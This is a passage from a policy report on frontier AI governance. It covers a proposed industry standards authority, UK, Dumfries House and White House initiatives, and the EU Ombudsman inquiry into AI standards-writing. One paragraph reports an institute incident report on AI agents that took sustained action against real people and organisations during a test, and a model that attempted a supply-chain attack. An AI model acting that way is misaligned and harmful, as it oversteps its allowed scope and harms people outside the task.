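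Competition is another argument for shared rules. Suppose a company would like to delay its next model by a month for more tests, but expects a rival to use that month to win its customers. It will probably release on time. If a rule obliges both companies to wait, the first can run its tests without losing those customers. Companies can therefore sincerely want a rule that each would break if left to itself. The authority would need a credible penalty, because companies would still be tempted to release early after signing.

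Opponents reply that members would choose rules that suit them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but asks who will write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting" (The Straits Times). Gomez has his own interests, since Cohere competes with all three founders and its framework had the lowest grade of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined. Stan cites two critics with less obvious stakes, Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg, who both doubt that the industry can police itself.

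In the water example, suppose the newest models of three members take over six, nine and twelve of the 20 simulated networks. A common trigger of five networks would oblige all three companies to add safeguards, while a trigger of 13 would oblige none of them, so each could save money by voting for 13. An outsider would see a single industry standard and might assume that experts had chosen it for safety reasons.

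Standards can also favour companies that host their own models over developers that release weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can easily meet a standard that requires a filter and identity checks on every user, but a developer that lets people download the weights can't, even if the model is weak. Li reports that some people in the industry fear this kind of barrier. It might be justified for the most dangerous models, since nobody can recall weights after release. But the companies deciding which models it applies to would be the ones that gain customers from it.

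The industry's record partly supports the critics. The same three companies helped to found the Frontier Model Forum with similar aims, yet Wan and colleagues found no sign that it had coordinated its members' disclosures. Zhu found that companies also weakened many of their existing commitments when they revised their frameworks. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

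Dividing the work would make sense. Developers know best how to get a model to perform in a test, how long the test takes and which details would help an attacker, so they should have a large role in writing the methods. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much danger is acceptable or what happens to a company that exceeds that limit. FINRA and the SEC divide authority in roughly this way, but the developers' plan lost that division when it lost federal oversight.

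It may be hard to find independent people for such a body. Li lists possible advisers to the authority, some not yet approached. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing office. The Carnegie report lists job changes among its own contributors. By publication, one had joined the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group had joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the necessary knowledge and how often the same people advise, regulate and work for the companies, though they aren't evidence that anyone changed their views for an employer.

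### Two British initiatives

The United Kingdom has tried to influence developers without a law. On 22 September 2026 its prime minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, explains how the institute intends to contribute. The institute wants to develop technical practices with companies and other governments, without seeking to make anything mandatory, and expects that these practices could later inform formal standards.

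The institute is starting now because risks have begun to appear while companies are still developing a model. Model cards and transparency reports cover models that are ready for release, so they come too late for an accident in the laboratory. *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's own 2026 incident report about AI agents that took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. The institute later described how it had made its test environment more secure, and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

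The institute isn't an AI developer, so neither SB 53 nor the EU code required it to report this. One report from a public body that doesn't sell a model can't establish that companies would be as open. But it is a useful precedent, because the institute published an embarrassing failure, then explained it and listed the repairs. Developers' safety documents in 2025 rarely contained anything comparable.

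The programme's main weakness is access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic didn't give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. The company made both decisions alone, though both may have been reasonable.

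The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to deal with this. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British rules. The government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a release. There is also no requirement to have developers' safety claims independently verified or to report incidents. If Parliament created a right of access, the institute could test a model without the developer's consent.

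The second British initiative is much more general. King Charles invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the resulting principles on 4 December. Under them, work at the frontier of AI should be prudent, humans should be accountable, and AI's benefits and burdens should be divided fairly. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

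LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, counts ten principles and says it isn't clear whether they bind anyone. One asks for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The water company could accept that phrase with a trigger of five networks or 15, and with or without a model card. Ditchley says the principles don't prescribe a regulatory system, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports the same, so it would be unfair to judge them as failed regulation. They may help people inside companies who want to argue for caution, but they add nothing on disclosure that an outsider could check.

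The institute's work is more promising because a technical practice can become a requirement that is clearly either met or not met. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers would have to turn them into practice, including by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

The White House has its own agreement with developers, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. Unlike the Dumfries House text, it sets deadlines. LaCasse reports that companies should set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. He found no stated consequence for missing a deadline.

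| Initiative | Who writes it | What a company would have to do | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Follow common rules on tests, incidents and audits | Not set out |
| UK best-practice programme | AI Security Institute, with industry and other governments | Nothing mandatory | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | Companies and others, in talks run by Ditchley | Follow ten general principles | None known |
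| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | White House and developers | Create safety teams, outside partnerships and compliance committees by set dates | None known |

### The complaint about Europe's standards committees

Formal standards bodies have more elaborate procedures than any of these groups, but they have also faced questions about who writes their standards. CEN and CENELEC, which write the harmonised standards for the AI Act, are private organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies lobbying, investigated their AI committee in late 2024 and concluded that more than half of its members came from companies and consultancies.

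The European Commission (2025) defended the process in a letter of 8 January, before the group published its findings. It wrote that its request to the two bodies had stressed inclusiveness and expertise in fundamental rights. It named five participating organisations, including the European trade union confederation and the children's rights group 5Rights, and said that such groups were far more active here than in the standards for other product safety laws. The Commission thus answered the charge that civil society was absent, but it didn't address whether a few groups with small budgets could keep up with companies that can pay staff to attend every meeting.

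A meeting a week later didn't settle the matter, according to the European Commission's summary of the dispute. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* sets out the group's complaint that the standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards, that they don't publish the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had failed to secure a balance of interests. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported the opening of the inquiry that September.

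The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to see the Commission's files as well as its answers. In her opening letter, she gave it until 27 October 2025 to hand over documents and promised not to share confidential ones without its agreement (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission sent a detailed response on 12 February 2026, according to her later letter to its president. The complainant could therefore read the reply but had to rely on the Ombudsman's judgement about the files, much as readers of a redacted safety framework rely on the auditor's judgement.

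On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that she had asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing AI standards work more openly. She found no maladministration. She said the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that transparency matters for any measure that will play a key part in carrying out EU law.

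The finding clears the Commission, the only party the Ombudsman could judge. It doesn't establish whether companies had too much influence on the standards. To find out, a reader would need the names, employers and minutes that the complaint was about, and could then trace how a requirement changed between drafts, as Zhu did for safety frameworks. The request came six weeks after the Commission gave the first standard, EN 18286, legal effect. The rest of the suite is unfinished, so publishing the minutes now would let outsiders follow the standards on matters such as accuracy and security while they can still object.
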